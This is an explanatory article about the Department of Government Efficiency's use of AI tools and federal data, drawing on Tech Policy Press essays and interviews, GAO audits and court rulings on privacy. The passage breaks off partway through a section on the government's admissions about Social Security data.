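# Tech Policy Press on DOGE and AI in the US federal government

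## What was DOGE, and how did Tech Policy Press cover it?

The Department of Government Efficiency (DOGE) was an initiative to cut the cost and size of the US federal government and modernize its technology. President Donald Trump created it by executive order on 20 January 2025, the first day of his second term. Despite its name, it was never a cabinet department, which only Congress can create. The businessman Elon Musk led it for its first four months. Its staff cancelled contracts, helped remove tens of thousands of federal workers and gained access to government databases. They also promoted the use of artificial intelligence (AI) to look for waste and do some of civil servants' work. Tech Policy Press, a nonprofit publication edited by Justin Hendrix, covered DOGE's use of AI and data through 2025 in interviews, essays and analysis, most of it critical.

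### From executive order to shutdown

Trump announced the plan for DOGE soon after the November 2024 election, promising that Musk would "dismantle Government Bureaucracy" and slash regulations and spending. The order that followed had a much less ambitious stated purpose, which was to modernize federal technology and software. Larkin (2025) quotes both the announcement and the order in *100 Days of DOGE*, a summary for Tech Policy Press.

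Trump built DOGE out of the US Digital Service, a technology office dating from the Obama years. His order renamed it the US DOGE Service and put it under an administrator who reports to the White House chief of staff. Within that office, according to the Congressional Research Service, the order set up a temporary organization to pursue an 18-month agenda and end on 4 July 2026. Every agency head also had to form a "DOGE team" inside the agency. The name DOGE therefore covered a renamed permanent office, a temporary body within it and teams across the government, which is why officials could later disagree about whether DOGE still existed.

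The plan for AI came from the General Services Administration (GSA), which handles procurement, buildings and shared technology for other federal agencies. In February 2025, Thomas Shedd, a former Tesla employee whom the new administration had put in charge of technology there, presented an "AI-first strategy" to deploy AI widely and automate much of the government's work. Larkin pieces together Shedd's reasoning from The New York Times and The Atlantic. AI would be a key part of reducing costs, and because many programs would still have to run after the staff cuts, Shedd saw a "huge opportunity for technology and automation to come in full force". He also suggested that coding agents, AI programs that write software, could replace employees across the government.

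The same month, The Washington Post quoted an unnamed official, described only as watching DOGE closely, who put it more bluntly: "The end goal is replacing the human workforce with machines." Larkin quotes this line to show what DOGE wanted, but it is one observer's reading of DOGE's aims. Shedd's remarks are better evidence, though they support a somewhat weaker claim. He talked about filling in for people who had left and about what AI might do, but he did not promise to automate everything a machine could handle.

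Larkin quotes Musk on AI only once. NBC had reported that DOGE would feed federal workers' emailed accounts of their week into a large language model, the kind of AI behind chatbots, to judge whether their jobs were critical. Musk denied this, saying that no such model was needed and that the emails were a check on whether employees "had a pulse".

Musk's post as a "special government employee" was time-limited, and he left DOGE on 30 May 2025. At a farewell press conference in the Oval Office, he told reporters that this was "not the end of DOGE, but really the beginning", according to Hendrix's *Transcript* (2025), which Tech Policy Press published the same day. He put DOGE's savings at more than $160 billion so far and was confident that they would reach a trillion dollars in time. Gerut (2025), in *Elon Musk just had his last day with DOGE*, reported Musk's complaint that DOGE had become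 a "scapegoat" for government cuts.

The Office of Personnel Management (OPM) holds the records of federal employees and job applicants. In November 2025 its director, Scott Kupor, told Reuters that DOGE "doesn't exist" and was no longer a "centralized entity". This was about eight months before the end date in Trump's order. Kupor soon qualified the remark, writing on X that DOGE might lack central leadership but that its principles remained "alive and well". Fortune (2025) recounted the exchange and also spoke to two federal employees who said that DOGE was still active.

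The temporary organization formally ended on 4 July 2026, and DOGE's website went dark. DOGE last claimed $215 billion in savings, well short of its original goals, according to *DOGE website deactivates after reaching self-termination deadline* (Mion, 2026). But the Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits federal agencies for Congress, pointed out in August 2026 that Trump's order set no end date for the wider US DOGE Service, and that its staff and the people placed in agencies could continue some of the same work. The White House had requested $35 million for the service in its April budget proposal, though a Republican congressman said at a hearing that the request "pretty much eliminated" DOGE. At the same hearing, E&E News reported, budget director Russ Vought said the administration did not plan a closing report on DOGE, so anyone who wants to know what it did must rely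 on court records, audits and journalism.

### Essays, a summary and a transcript

Tech Policy Press publishes on the relationship between technology and democracy. Hendrix is its chief executive and editor. He previously directed NYC Media Lab and spent over a decade at The Economist, in roles that included business development. In the DOGE coverage he mostly appears as an interviewer. The essays express their writers' views, which are not necessarily his.

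The first notable essay, *Anatomy of an AI Coup* (Salvaggio, 2025), appeared on 9 February 2025, less than three weeks after Trump's order. In it, Eryk Salvaggio, a fellow at the publication, described AI as "a technology for manufacturing excuses" and warned that democracy was at stake. In March, Ben Green, who teaches information and public policy at the University of Michigan, called the plan to spread AI through the government "wildly dangerous". Harvard's Berkman Klein Center, in *DOGE Plan to Push AI Across the US Federal Government* (2025), highlighted his description of engineers who walk into government departments with "swashbuckling confidence". On 3 June, Green published a more measured essay on why reforming government with AI is harder than it looks.

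Some critics of DOGE still saw a place for AI in government. On 2 May, in *DOGE Is Using AI To Centralize Government Power*, Gordon and Kleiman (2025) argued that DOGE had commandeered the civic technology movement, but that AI was still one of the few ways back to democratic input and real efficiency. Nathan Sanders and the security technologist Bruce Schneier argued similarly that September in Tech Policy Press' *DOGE's Flops Shouldn't Spell Doom for AI in Government*. They accused Trump, Musk and DOGE of overriding the safeguards on government technology, but held that a technology can be separated from the people who use it. They open the copy on Schneier's own site, Schneier on Security's *DOGE's Flops Shouldn't Spell Doom for AI in Government* (2025), by saying that a different administration could put the same tools to better use. Tech Policy Press' contributors mostly disagreed about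 whether AI had any place in government after DOGE, and hardly disagreed about whether DOGE had used it well.

In a summary published on 1 May, CJ Larkin, a graduate student in public policy at Georgetown University, sorted DOGE's reported uses of AI into two groups, analyzing government data and building tools for agencies. Almost every case comes from another newsroom: Wired on the Army and on software for mass layoffs, Reuters on the monitoring of employees, The Washington Post on the Department of Education, and CNN on immigration databases. The summary is therefore a good guide to what reporters had found by the end of April 2025, but it is only as reliable as their reports, several of which relied on anonymous sources. Larkin is often careful about this, writing that it "remains unclear exactly how DOGE is utilizing federal data for AI models" and including denials from Musk and the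 Environmental Protection Agency. Larkin wrongly names Vought as director of OPM, when he ran the budget office. The summary ends with Larkin writing that, to "many observers", DOGE and its use of AI are fundamentally anti-democratic.

The transcript of 30 May is the nearest thing in the coverage to primary evidence, because it records at length what Trump and Musk said DOGE was doing, though it can't show whether DOGE did it. Trump praised the "geniuses with an engineering mindset" whom DOGE had installed and said they were at their best working with computers. Musk described the work as going through millions of line items and asking whether each made sense, gave unused software licences as an example, and called it "mostly just a lot of hard work". In his introduction, Hendrix noted that it was contested whether DOGE had saved any money, and that by some estimates it could cost more than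 it saved. He also warned that various claims by the two men were false or misleading.

This coverage is mostly argument, with some summaries of other people's reporting. The articles listed under Tech Policy Press' *DOGE* heading cover subjects as varied as disability rights, domestic violence and immigration enforcement, but the range of opinion about DOGE itself is narrow. None of Hendrix's nine guests in the four 2025 interviews described below came from DOGE. They included a former Biden White House official and a strategist from the American Civil Liberties Union, which had requested government documents about DOGE's access to veterans' data. These pieces explain what informed critics feared and why, but readers looking for DOGE's defence have to go to the transcript or elsewhere.

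### Hendrix's interviews

Hendrix recorded his first interview on the subject while the facts were still coming in. Tech Policy Press' *A National Heist?* (2025), published on 9 February, was a conversation with the law professor David Kaye and with Yaël Eisenstat, who works on policy at Cybersecurity for Democracy at New York University. In the episode notes, the publication placed Musk at "center stage" as DOGE moved to gut federal agencies and gave the theme as the relationship between technology and power, but did not mention AI.

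On 16 March, in *A Conversation with Dr. Alondra Nelson on AI and Democracy*, Hendrix (2025) introduced DOGE as an effort that was gutting federal agencies, with the "stated intent" of having AI systems take over key functions of government. He asked Nelson, who had led work on AI policy in the Biden White House, to imagine a change of administration in five years. He expected more AI in federal agencies by then, doubted that rehiring large numbers of people would be popular, and assumed the answer would not be to "get AI out of government entirely". Nelson replied that this had never been the answer, and that the Biden administration had also wanted more AI in agencies, but under different values.

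Hendrix then asked how a new government would undo the commercial relationships, the data practices, and the ties between federal workers and the systems they had come to use. He thought this would take time and would amount to restoring something democratic to the federal government, which is about as close as he comes in these interviews to stating his own position. Nelson granted that some of what DOGE built in would carry forward, but she was more hopeful. She argued that DOGE itself had shown how fast a government can reset its norms.

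Tech Policy Press published the interview *DOGE and the United States of AI* on 6 April 2025, the day after more than 1,400 "Hands Off" protests against Trump's policies. Hendrix had four guests: Salvaggio; Rebecca Williams of the American Civil Liberties Union; Emily Tavoulareas, who was documenting the founding of the US Digital Service; and Matthew Kirschenbaum, a professor of English. The episode notes say, sceptically, that DOGE sought to install AI systems to "purportedly identify wasteful spending and reduce the federal workforce". The guests discussed earlier attempts to improve government services with technology, the apparent ideology behind DOGE and, again, what might come after it.

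In September, after Musk had left and DOGE was making fewer headlines, Hendrix spoke to Green and to Maddy Dwyer, a policy analyst at the Center for Democracy and Technology who had studied efficiency drives in 29 states. Looking back over the year's coverage, Hendrix (2025), in *Following DOGE, US States Pursue 'Efficiency' Initiatives*, said that DOGE had "signaled a kind of interest" in using AI to root out purported fraud or inefficiency, and "also potentially to replace government labor". He cautiously described an interest and a possibility, and did not say that AI had replaced anyone.

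Hendrix also doubted the "narrative" that DOGE was in the past. Dwyer's findings suggested to him that states were picking up the general idea, and after referring to DOGE's activities in Washington in the past tense, he corrected himself to add that it "continues to engage in" them. Later in the conversation, he raised an idea he credited to Salvaggio, that AI serves politicians as an excuse, so it hardly matters whether it works. He asked his guests whether they thought this was true, and Green did.

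He then returned to a question he had asked Nelson in March. Governments change hands and enthusiasm for a technology can fade, he said, and he asked, if a government has adopted AI "poorly", "what do you do next?" Green found it hard to answer because so much depends on who is in power. The Trump administration might not regard a bad rollout as a failure, he said, while a government acting in good faith would notice the mistakes and the unimpressed staff, and might return at least to Biden-era rules that required agencies to justify each use. But Green feared a kind of limbo like the one he had seen in the "smart cities" movement of the previous decade, when officials who had committed themselves to a technology met a backlash and did not know what to do instead.

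DOGE still came up in Hendrix's interviews on 7 June 2026, four weeks before the temporary organization ended. Hendrix (2026) suggested in *Contemplating 'Muskism' and the Age of Trillionaires* to the historian Quinn Slobodian and the writer Ben Tarnoff that, on their view, Musk was "generally above the law". Slobodian disagreed, because he thought DOGE had shown the limits of Musk's power. When Musk tried to become the government, Slobodian said, he "kind of face-planted" because he could not do the slow work of winning consent that governments have spent centuries learning.

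## What AI tools did DOGE use, and could they do the government's work?

The AI-first strategy was a plan to automate much of civil servants' work, but the tools that reporters found in 2025 were more modest. Of the five that Larkin listed at the end of DOGE's first 100 days, three were older than DOGE and one may never have existed. Reporters found two more later that year: a program for choosing contracts to cancel at the Department of Veterans Affairs (VA), and a tool for cutting regulations. Ben Green argued in two essays that AI was a poor substitute for civil servants. He was mostly right about DOGE, but AI has since improved enough that part of his argument no longer holds.

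### The tools on Larkin's list

GSAi is a chatbot for employees of the General Services Administration. Wired first reported that DOGE had given it to 1,500 of them. Around 150 people had used it in a February pilot, according to Fortune (2025). An internal memo that Wired saw suggested using it to draft emails, summarize text and write code. Employees were not to paste in nonpublic information.

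The GSA, not DOGE, created GSAi. A GSA spokesperson said the agency had been developing it in-house for 18 months, starting under President Biden. Dataconomy (2025) traced it to a small GSA team called 10x, which designed it as a platform for testing AI, not as a productivity tool. DOGE's allies then pushed to release it sooner.

GSAi was an ordinary chatbot at launch, though Larkin gives it as an example of the "coding agents" that Thomas Shedd thought could replace employees. An agency official cited in FedScoop's *GSA debuts new generative AI tool for workers* said it was not meant for official decisions and had no access to the agency's own knowledge bases. The official said GSA was measuring the tool's success by how many people used it, not by hours or workers saved.

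AutoRIF takes its name from "reduction in force", the government's term for mass layoffs. The Department of Defense developed it more than 20 years ago. Wired saw screenshots that appeared to show DOGE editing AutoRIF's code. According to The Independent's *DOGE plans to roll out new software to speed up job cuts*, sources told Reuters that developers at the Office of Personnel Management (OPM) had turned the program into a web tool under direction from Musk and DOGE officials. DOGE had not publicly confirmed the update, but OPM openly lists help with AutoRIF among its services to agencies on its *Reductions in Force* page.

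Larkin calls AutoRIF an AI tool, which is doubtful. It produces the lists that determine who stays in a layoff, using facts such as seniority and veteran status, and ordinary software can do that with fixed rules. In *Seems a bit DOGE-y*, an analysis for the privacy group EPIC, Kunkler (2025) noted that AutoRIF was built to assist human decision-makers and that it was unclear how DOGE had changed it.

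Wired reported that the Army was using its own tool, CamoGPT, to search its records for references to diversity, equity, inclusion and accessibility programs. The Army confirmed this but did not explain how the search worked. CamoGPT's development began in autumn 2023 and its first users got it in spring 2024, according to Comanse (2025) in *Army Intelligence*, so this too was an existing tool that the new administration put to a new purpose. The U.S. Army's *Enhancing Military Operational Effectiveness through the Integration of CAMO and NIPR GPT* recommends having a subject expert check its answers.

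DOGE's use of AI is hardest to establish for the "five bullet points" emails about federal workers' week. NBC Bay Area's *DOGE will use AI to assess the responses of federal workers*, which Musk denied, cited three sources who expected a language model to read the replies. That is evidence only of a plan. Wired later reported that DOGE had run Meta's Llama 2 on its own machines to process federal workers' replies to a different email, the "Fork in the Road" offer that invited them to resign. According to Mezha's summary of the report, Wired could not confirm the same use for the five-point emails. Salvaggio (2025), in *Musk, AI, and the Weaponization of 'Administrative Error'*, confused the two emails and wrote that Llama 2 had classified the five-point replies. Wired's report therefore doesn't refute Musk's denial, though it makes NBC's story more plausible.

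The Washington Post reported that DOGE fed sensitive data into AI software at the Department of Education to review all the money the department paid out. The staff reached the software through Azure, Microsoft's cloud service, which offers models from many companies. The Daily Herald reported that it was unclear which ones they had used. DOGE and Microsoft declined to comment. A department spokesperson, Madi Biedermann, told MeriTalk that there was "nothing inappropriate or nefarious going on" and that the DOGE staff were federal employees with the necessary clearances. In that reply, she addressed who had access to the data but not whether the software could tell useful spending from waste.

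### Contracts and regulations

The best evidence of how well DOGE's AI worked comes from the VA, because a source gave ProPublica the code. Sahil Lavingia, a software engineer with no background in government or health care, started on 17 March 2025 and finished a first version the next day, using AI to help write it. The program gave a language model roughly the first 2,500 words of each contract. The model was to label a contract "munchable", meaning the VA could cancel it, unless it directly supported patient care. It flagged more than 2,000 contracts.

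ProPublica showed the code to half a dozen experts, who all found it flawed. The opening pages of a contract contain little detail, and Lavingia's instructions did not explain how the VA operates or which contracts the law requires. The model marked a core part of the agency's procurement system as "munchable" and, according to a companion ProPublica article, did the same to a contract for internet service. It also valued more than a thousand contracts at $34 million each, though some were worth as little as $35,000. The correct values were in public databases, so a language model was not needed to find them.

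Lavingia told ProPublica, "I would never recommend someone run my code and do what it says." He said that VA employees corrected the errors and that nobody cancelled a contract "without human review", and the VA also described multiple reviews by its own staff. ProPublica found at least two dozen contracts that the program had flagged and the VA had cancelled, including one for maintaining a gene-sequencing device used in cancer research, but could not establish how many cancellations the program had caused. The reviews may not have been thorough, since earlier that year, before Lavingia arrived, staff sometimes had only hours to justify keeping a contract, and one internal email limited them to 255 characters.

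Green told Hendrix in September that he had "gasped" on reading that someone had written the code in a day, "and then it was implemented". His account leaves out the review, but his larger complaint is right, because code that a newcomer wrote in a day shouldn't be used to sort tens of thousands of contracts, even as a first pass.

The AI Deregulation Decision Tool was more ambitious. Sanders and Schneier wrote on Schneier on Security that DOGE meant to use it to eliminate about half of nearly 200,000 federal rules. They think AI is well suited to part of this job, such as finding outdated or redundant provisions, and point out that people in Ireland have done this kind of nonpartisan revision by hand. But they object to DOGE's aim. If officials decide in advance that half the rules should go, they are no longer using the software to identify obsolete rules, and a more accurate model would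 not fix that. They judged that DOGE had few successful examples of automation by September 2025.

### Why Green expected false accusations

Green's first essay, which the Berkman Klein Center had highlighted, appeared on 6 March 2025, before Lavingia joined DOGE. Green begins with Michigan's unemployment agency, which adopted an algorithm called MiDAS to catch fraud and replace a third of its staff. Suspected fraud cases rose fivefold and the agency's revenue rose 23-fold, but 93% of the accusations later proved wrong. People who were falsely accused waited through years of litigation to get their money back.

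Green does not specify which accusations the 93% covers or whether a person had looked at them first, so the figure could describe a system that decided alone or one that passed suspects to an investigator. If 93% of all the accusations were wrong, then for every 100 suspected cases the agency once had, it now had 500, of which only 35 were real.

He says such failures recur because engineers underestimate how complicated government is. In a study he ran with colleagues, computer scientists wrote software to advise people on their eligibility for bankruptcy relief. They finished quickly, and one remarked that "this seems very simple". The programs were full of errors and legal misconceptions, yet 79% of the programmers said they would be comfortable with their tool replacing judges in bankruptcy court. The study is about programmers' confidence, not AI's ability, so better models do not refute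 it. They may even increase overconfidence by letting a newcomer produce a plausible program in a day.

Musk had said that a trillion dollars could come from waste, fraud and abuse alone. Green reasoned that people who believe this will worry more about missing a fraud than about marking an honest contract as fraudulent.

Even an accurate fraud detector can produce mostly false positives when fraud is rare. Suppose, using invented numbers, that 1% of 100,000 contracts are fraudulent and a detector correctly classifies 95% of both the fraudulent and the honest ones. It flags 950 of the 1,000 fraudulent contracts and 4,950 of the 99,000 honest ones, so 84% of its 5,900 flags are wrong. At 99% accuracy, half the flags would still be wrong. The detector helps an investigator, who has 5,900 contracts to read instead of 100,000, but anyone who cancels every flagged contract will mostly be cancelling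 honest ones.

Green also expected DOGE to misread the data. Musk had posted a count of people over 100 whom the Social Security database listed as alive, and was outraged that millions of them were supposedly getting checks. The count was correct, but the records lacked dates of death, and almost none of these people were receiving payments. The agency had considered fixing the records but decided it wasn't worth the cost. Green wrote that contracts are easy to misread in a similar way because agencies often split a program among several contracts that look redundant to a machine.

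In March Green blamed the Social Security error on arrogance, since Musk could have asked an expert. By September he had changed his mind. He told Hendrix that, according to later reporting, a DOGE engineer at the agency had known the claim was false and had tried to tell Musk, who "just didn't care". If that is right, the episode is weaker evidence that engineers misunderstand government and stronger evidence that DOGE's leaders ignored people who understood it. The VA code fits Green's original argument better, because within two weeks of his essay a confident outsider had written a program that misread contracts for much the same reasons he gave.

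### Green's three challenges, 18 months on

By June 2025, Green was writing for a wider audience than DOGE's opponents, including officials in both parties who hoped AI would improve government. *Using AI to Reform Government is Much Harder Than it Looks* (Green, 2025) gave them three reasons for caution.

The first is that doing well on a test doesn't show that a model can do the job. A model can pass the bar exam and still invent answers to legal questions, because practicing law is different from answering exam questions. Green said the same of programming. Models did nearly perfectly on interview exercises, but government programmers must also follow security rules, fit their code into complex systems and keep it easy to maintain, and AI was "unable to manage all of these tasks".

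This claim about programming is out of date. As of late 2026, AI agents often finish software tasks that would take a skilled person a day or more, and AI writes most of the code at the leading AI companies. Shedd's idea of using coding agents in government now looks like the most realistic part of his plan, though it sounded fanciful to many critics in early 2025.

The general point about tests has held up better because it does not depend on how good the models are. Two models with the same exam score can perform differently on an agency's own work, so an agency that chooses by score may not get the model that suits it.

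The second challenge Green describes is fitting a tool into people's work. Officials in Allegheny County, Pennsylvania, gave social workers an algorithm to help decide which families to investigate for child maltreatment. It predicted a child's safety over two years, but the social workers cared most about whether the child was safe now, so they often ignored it. GSAi had a milder version of this problem. One employee called it "about as good as an intern", with "generic and guessable answers".

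Chatbots have since become more useful to federal workers, though nobody seems to know by how much. In *Keeping a human in the AI loop is 'untenable' due to cuts* (Will, 2026), a State Department official estimates that the department's chatbot saves people about two hours a week. That is worth having, but it is only about 5% of a 40-hour week, far too little to replace a worker. An official at the National Institutes of Health said that his institute had moved in the past year from AI for personal productivity to "purpose-built applications", which is close to what Green recommended. GSA had looked into extending its chatbot across the government, and its chief AI officer, Zach Whitman, told FedScoop in 2026 that his team was still working to measure what agencies gained from such tools.

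The third challenge is human oversight, which matters most for judging DOGE because the main defence of the VA code was that "a human reviewed it". Green objects that people tend to defer to a machine's advice even when it is wrong, a tendency called automation bias. Police have arrested Black men because of plainly mistaken facial-recognition matches, and one of the men spent ten days in jail. According to Green, showing users an explanation of the advice doesn't help, since it makes them trust bad advice more. Staff in Allegheny County did ignore the machine, but Green told Hendrix that even people who override a tool are bad at knowing when they should.

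In October 2026 Rudolf Rojas, an IT program manager and security lead at the Department of Agriculture, questioned human review for a different reason. He told a conference that keeping a person in the loop was "untenable" because "we just don't have the resources anymore". Will reported that Rojas still wanted AI agents to have minimal privileges, on well-analysed networks under continuous monitoring. An adviser at Customs and Border Protection defended human review at the same event, so this was one official's view, not government policy.

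Rojas's controls would limit the damage an agent could do to a network, but they would not catch a mistake like the VA program's, where the software stayed within its permissions and got a contract's purpose wrong. Someone who knows the work has to notice that, and cuts to staff and contractors leave fewer such people. It is hard to argue for replacing staff with AI while also giving assurances that staff will check the AI.

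Green proposes that agencies be required to show, before adopting a tool, that it is reliable for its intended purpose, that workers find it useful, and that it improves their decisions. A useful test can be quick, which matters because models now change every few months and evidence may be out of date by the time an agency has collected it. Comparing the VA program's output with the public record for 50 contracts would probably have exposed the $34 million error in an afternoon. GSA's pilot could also have been such a test if the agency had measured something other than adoption.

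### What the cuts saved

DOGE measured its success by the money it saved. According to Green, it posted a "wall of receipts" on 19 February 2025, claiming $16.5 billion in savings from cancelled contracts, many of which had ended years before or under earlier administrations. Within about two weeks, DOGE had revised 40% of the entries and deleted the five largest. Green put the corrected total at about $8 billion, with further errors remaining.

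The claims then grew much larger but no easier to check. GAO's *DOGE Wall of Receipts* (2026), an audit published in August, examined the page as it stood on 7 July. DOGE claimed $215 billion in total savings, of which $110 billion came from the contracts, grants and leases that GAO examined. GAO could not verify how DOGE had arrived at 96% of the grant savings. Of the $61 billion claimed for contracts, GAO found that $27.4 billion came from contracts that no agency had terminated, though that figure may be slightly too high because of missing records from the US Agency for International Development.

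DOGE said it calculated the savings from a contract by taking the most the government could ever spend on it and subtracting the amount committed so far. This is a bit like counting the unused part of a credit limit as savings. DOGE followed this method for only 27.5% of the contract savings it claimed. It also kept claiming $1.7 billion for a military health contract after agreeing to leave that contract alone. GAO looked more closely at 21 contracts, too few to generalize from, and found $77.8 million that agencies had actually freed up, plus possible future savings. In at least one case DOGE claimed too little, counting no savings from a COVID-19 testing contract from which the health department had recovered about $50 million.

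Salvaggio reached the same conclusion by citing The Atlantic's finding that federal spending in February and March 2025 was 7% higher than a year earlier. That proves little, since total spending depends on much besides DOGE. GAO's audit is far better evidence. It confirms Green's early criticism on a larger scale, but does not show that DOGE saved nothing. It also does not show how much AI contributed, because GAO checked how DOGE had calculated its savings, not how it had chosen what to cut.

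A month later, GAO's *DHS Contracts* (2026) concluded that the reported savings from contracts terminated at the Department of Homeland Security "will not fully materialize". The government often has to pay to end a contract early.

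## What federal data did DOGE reach, and what have courts and auditors found?

In *The AI State is a Surveillance State* (Salvaggio, 2025), a Tech Policy Press essay published on 12 March 2025, Eryk Salvaggio argued that DOGE's tools were government surveillance disguised by the label "AI". He worried more about the personal data behind the tools than about the tools themselves, and he was largely right about the data. A federal judge has since ruled that OPM broke privacy law by opening its records to DOGE, and the government has admitted that DOGE staff improperly shared Social Security data. But Salvaggio exaggerated AI's role, and his fear that officials would use the data to silence critics remains unproved.

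### The report behind the Privacy Act

Salvaggio built his essay around *Records, Computers and the Rights of Citizens*, a report by an advisory committee to the former Department of Health, Education, and Welfare. He dates it to 1972, when the committee first met, but it came out in 1973 and cites newspaper articles from May of that year. Most members did not at first consider computer records an urgent issue, but they changed their minds after hearing more than 100 witnesses. The committee proposed a code for all automated systems of personal data, with criminal penalties for breaking it. It wrote that no such system should be secret, that people should be able to see and correct their own records, and that an organization should get a person's consent before using their information for a purpose other than the one it was collected for.

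Congress put much of this into the Privacy Act of 1974, which applies only to federal agencies. It limits how they may share records about individuals and requires them to keep those records secure. Salvaggio says it "assured firewalls" between agencies, which is a little strong, because the Act has exceptions. One lets an agency share a record with its own employees who need it for their work. Much of the later litigation was about whether DOGE's staff were employees of the agencies whose data they wanted, and whether they needed it.

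HEW did not oppose bigger databases either. Salvaggio quotes a warning from the foreword by Caspar Weinberger, President Nixon's HEW secretary, but Weinberger also called a well-used computer system "a powerful management tool". He wanted better records to remove errors and overpayments from the welfare rolls, which is close to DOGE's stated aim, though he thought more centralized records would be a "double-edged sword".

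Salvaggio took two warnings from the committee. It worried about "dragnet behavior", meaning screening everyone in a population to find the few with some characteristic. Its example was a national register of drivers who had lost their licences. States found it cheaper to check every applicant than to pick out suspicious ones, and the computer produced about 5,000 possible matches a day. Staff cut these to 500 by hand, but a quarter of those were still wrong. As a result, 125 innocent people a day might have to prove that no state had revoked their licence, and at least one state put the burden of proof entirely on them.

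The committee also worried about insiders. It thought most systems could keep intruders out, and the harder problem was "how to prevent 'authorized' access for 'unauthorized' purposes", since most leaks came from employees who took bribes or did favours for outsiders. Salvaggio saw the same danger in DOGE. He cited a court declaration by Tiffany Flick, a retired Social Security official, who said a DOGE engineer had wanted to work on the agency's data remotely from OPM's offices, with people from DOGE and the White House around him.

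### Models and merged databases

Salvaggio also claimed that any model trained on government data "is a central repository of data", which is much too strong. Training adjusts the numbers inside a model until it predicts text well. The model may memorize some records and repeat them, which is a privacy risk, and it is hard to remove a record from the model. But nobody can rely on it to return a particular person's file, and it may produce a false one.

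Sending records to a model that has already been trained, by contrast, doesn't change the numbers inside it. The main risk is that the company running the model keeps a copy of the records. In an April 2025 letter that Larkin quotes, forty-eight Democratic members of Congress warned that sensitive data would pass into "the possession of a system's operator".

Ordinary software can merge two agencies' files without AI if both contain Social Security numbers, and the result is a central repository. In 1973 the HEW committee judged the prospect of a master file on nearly everybody "currently remote", partly because agencies kept their files in incompatible formats. Salvaggio is right that this protection is gone, but language models are not the main reason.

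Reporters found that DOGE joined databases and sent records to a hosted model. For example, it sent the Department of Education's payment data to AI software on Microsoft's cloud. Neither Salvaggio nor Larkin cites a report of anyone training a model on federal records. Salvaggio mentions a DOGE assistant "trained on Musk's Grok language model", but that phrase refers to the model its developers used, not to government data.

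The most serious report of merging in Larkin's summary came from CNN, which said DOGE was developing a database to speed up deportations. The project used data from the tax authorities, the Social Security Administration and the Department of Health and Human Services, and had support from the software company Palantir. The plan was to go beyond criminal investigations and find people with civil immigration violations. Musk defended this kind of work in general terms in a February 2025 Fox News interview, quoted in *Judge: Federal government lawyers 'barely defend'...* (Rogelberg, 2026). He said the government's biggest vulnerability to fraud was that its databases "don't talk to each other". He had a point, since an agency that pays pensions needs to know who has died. But people gave these agencies their details to pay tax or get benefits, and the committee's rule about consent would have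 prevented the government from using those details to deport them.

The evidence is better for SAVE, a Department of Homeland Security system for checking immigrants' status. NPR described its expansion in Michigan Public's *The Trump administration admits even more ways DOGE accessed sensitive personal data* (2026). By mid-August 2025 the administration had linked SAVE to Social Security records, so officials could check someone's citizenship using a name, a date of birth and the last four digits of a Social Security number. The department encouraged states to run their voter rolls through SAVE, which has wrongly flagged US citizens.

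This is a dragnet in the committee's sense, and it confirms Salvaggio's warning about screening. DOGE's own search for illegal voters also found far fewer than its leaders had suggested. Antonio Gracias, an investor working with DOGE at the Social Security Administration, spoke of "thousands" of noncitizens in a handful of states. At the end of April 2025 he said DOGE had referred 57 cases for prosecution, and that these people "may or may not have voted". The larger immigration database is harder to assess. In January 2026 a court was still blocking most sharing of tax data with Homeland Security, so the database largely lacked one of the main sources CNN had named.

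Larkin also covered reports that DOGE was using AI to watch federal employees. According to Reuters, Trump officials told staff in early April 2025 that DOGE was searching at least one agency's communications for hostility to the president. The Guardian reported that organizations working with the Environmental Protection Agency had warned their own staff that an AI tool was monitoring calls and meetings with the agency. The agency said it was looking at AI to improve "administrative efficiencies", but denied using it to make personnel decisions with DOGE. An agency can monitor calls without using them in personnel decisions, so the denial, at least as Larkin reports it, leaves open whether the monitoring took place. The evidence for it is also thin, because both stories rely on what people had heard from officials or colleagues, and none of the rulings and audits below tested them. Even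 a false rumour might make employees careful about what they say, which is the effect Salvaggio feared.

### The Treasury and Social Security cases

In the week of Salvaggio's essay, Judge Colleen Kollar-Kotelly refused to block DOGE's access to the Treasury's payment data. She wrote that "merely asserting" a higher risk of a catastrophic breach was not enough for a preliminary injunction, a court order that restrains one side until the case is decided. Salvaggio accepted that the law "understandably cannot function in anticipation of abuses". But he was wrong that DOGE now had access. A New York court had separately barred the Treasury's DOGE team from the payment systems, and its order stayed fully in force until 11 April, according to GAO's *Treasury Needs to Fully Implement Data Protection Controls* (2026).

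GAO also described a breach on 30 January 2025, when a DOGE employee at the Treasury, without approval, emailed two DOGE team members at the GSA an unencrypted file with the names of more than 350 people and the amounts that the US Agency for International Development had paid them. The Treasury bureau's security software was not set up to catch such emails, and staff found this one only when they examined the employee's laptop after the employee resigned. The bureau had also mistakenly given the employee the ability to change data in a payment system for about a day, though GAO found no sign of any changes. The bureau had fully implemented five of the 14 security controls that GAO selected, but none of the five that govern who gets access.

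Kollar-Kotelly ruled for the government again in March 2026, this time on the whole case. According to Bloomberg Government's *DOGE Defeats Unions' Bid to Deny Access to Treasury Payment Data* (2026), she ruled that the unions had not shown a "final agency action", which plaintiffs must identify under the Administrative Procedure Act. The government could therefore win without showing that the access was proper.

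The challenge over Social Security data went better for the plaintiffs at first. On 20 March 2025 a federal judge temporarily blocked DOGE from the data, comparing its nearly unlimited access to "hitting a fly with a sledgehammer". MeriTalk reported that under her April injunction, DOGE could receive only anonymized data, and only trained and vetted staff could handle it. The full Fourth Circuit appeals court, which covers Maryland, kept the limits in place on 30 April. Judge Robert King wrote that DOGE had enjoyed more access than "all but the few most experienced and trusted" agency employees, according to Bloomberg Government's *Split 4th Cir. Upholds DOGE Social Security Access Restrictions* (2025).

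On 6 June 2025 the Supreme Court lifted the limits while the case continued. The emergency decision did not settle whether DOGE's access was legal. In August, a Fourth Circuit panel cited it when overturning an injunction that covered the Treasury, the Department of Education and OPM (Sandiford, 2025, *Federal appeals court gives DOGE access to sensitive data at several agencies*).

Judge Julius Richardson's opinion in that case is the best legal defence of DOGE. He reasoned that its staff had a "broad and open-ended duty" to improve the agencies' technology and could hardly know what needed improving before they had looked around. The Jackpot's *DOGE Can Maintain Access to Federal Personnel Data, Court Rules* quotes him as saying that asking them to explain beforehand exactly what they needed demanded "something just short of clairvoyance".

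### What the government admitted

Later in August 2025, Chuck Borges, the Social Security Administration's chief data officer, filed a whistleblower disclosure. He alleged that, after the Supreme Court's decision, DOGE staff copied a live database with sensitive information on more than 300 million Americans to a cloud server that lacked independent security controls. He also alleged that DOGE officials got access restored for two of their staff the day after the March order. Borges resigned on 29 August.

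On 16 January 2026 Justice Department lawyers corrected testimony that Social Security officials had given in the lawsuit. Michigan Public sets out the admissions, which are mostly about March 2025:

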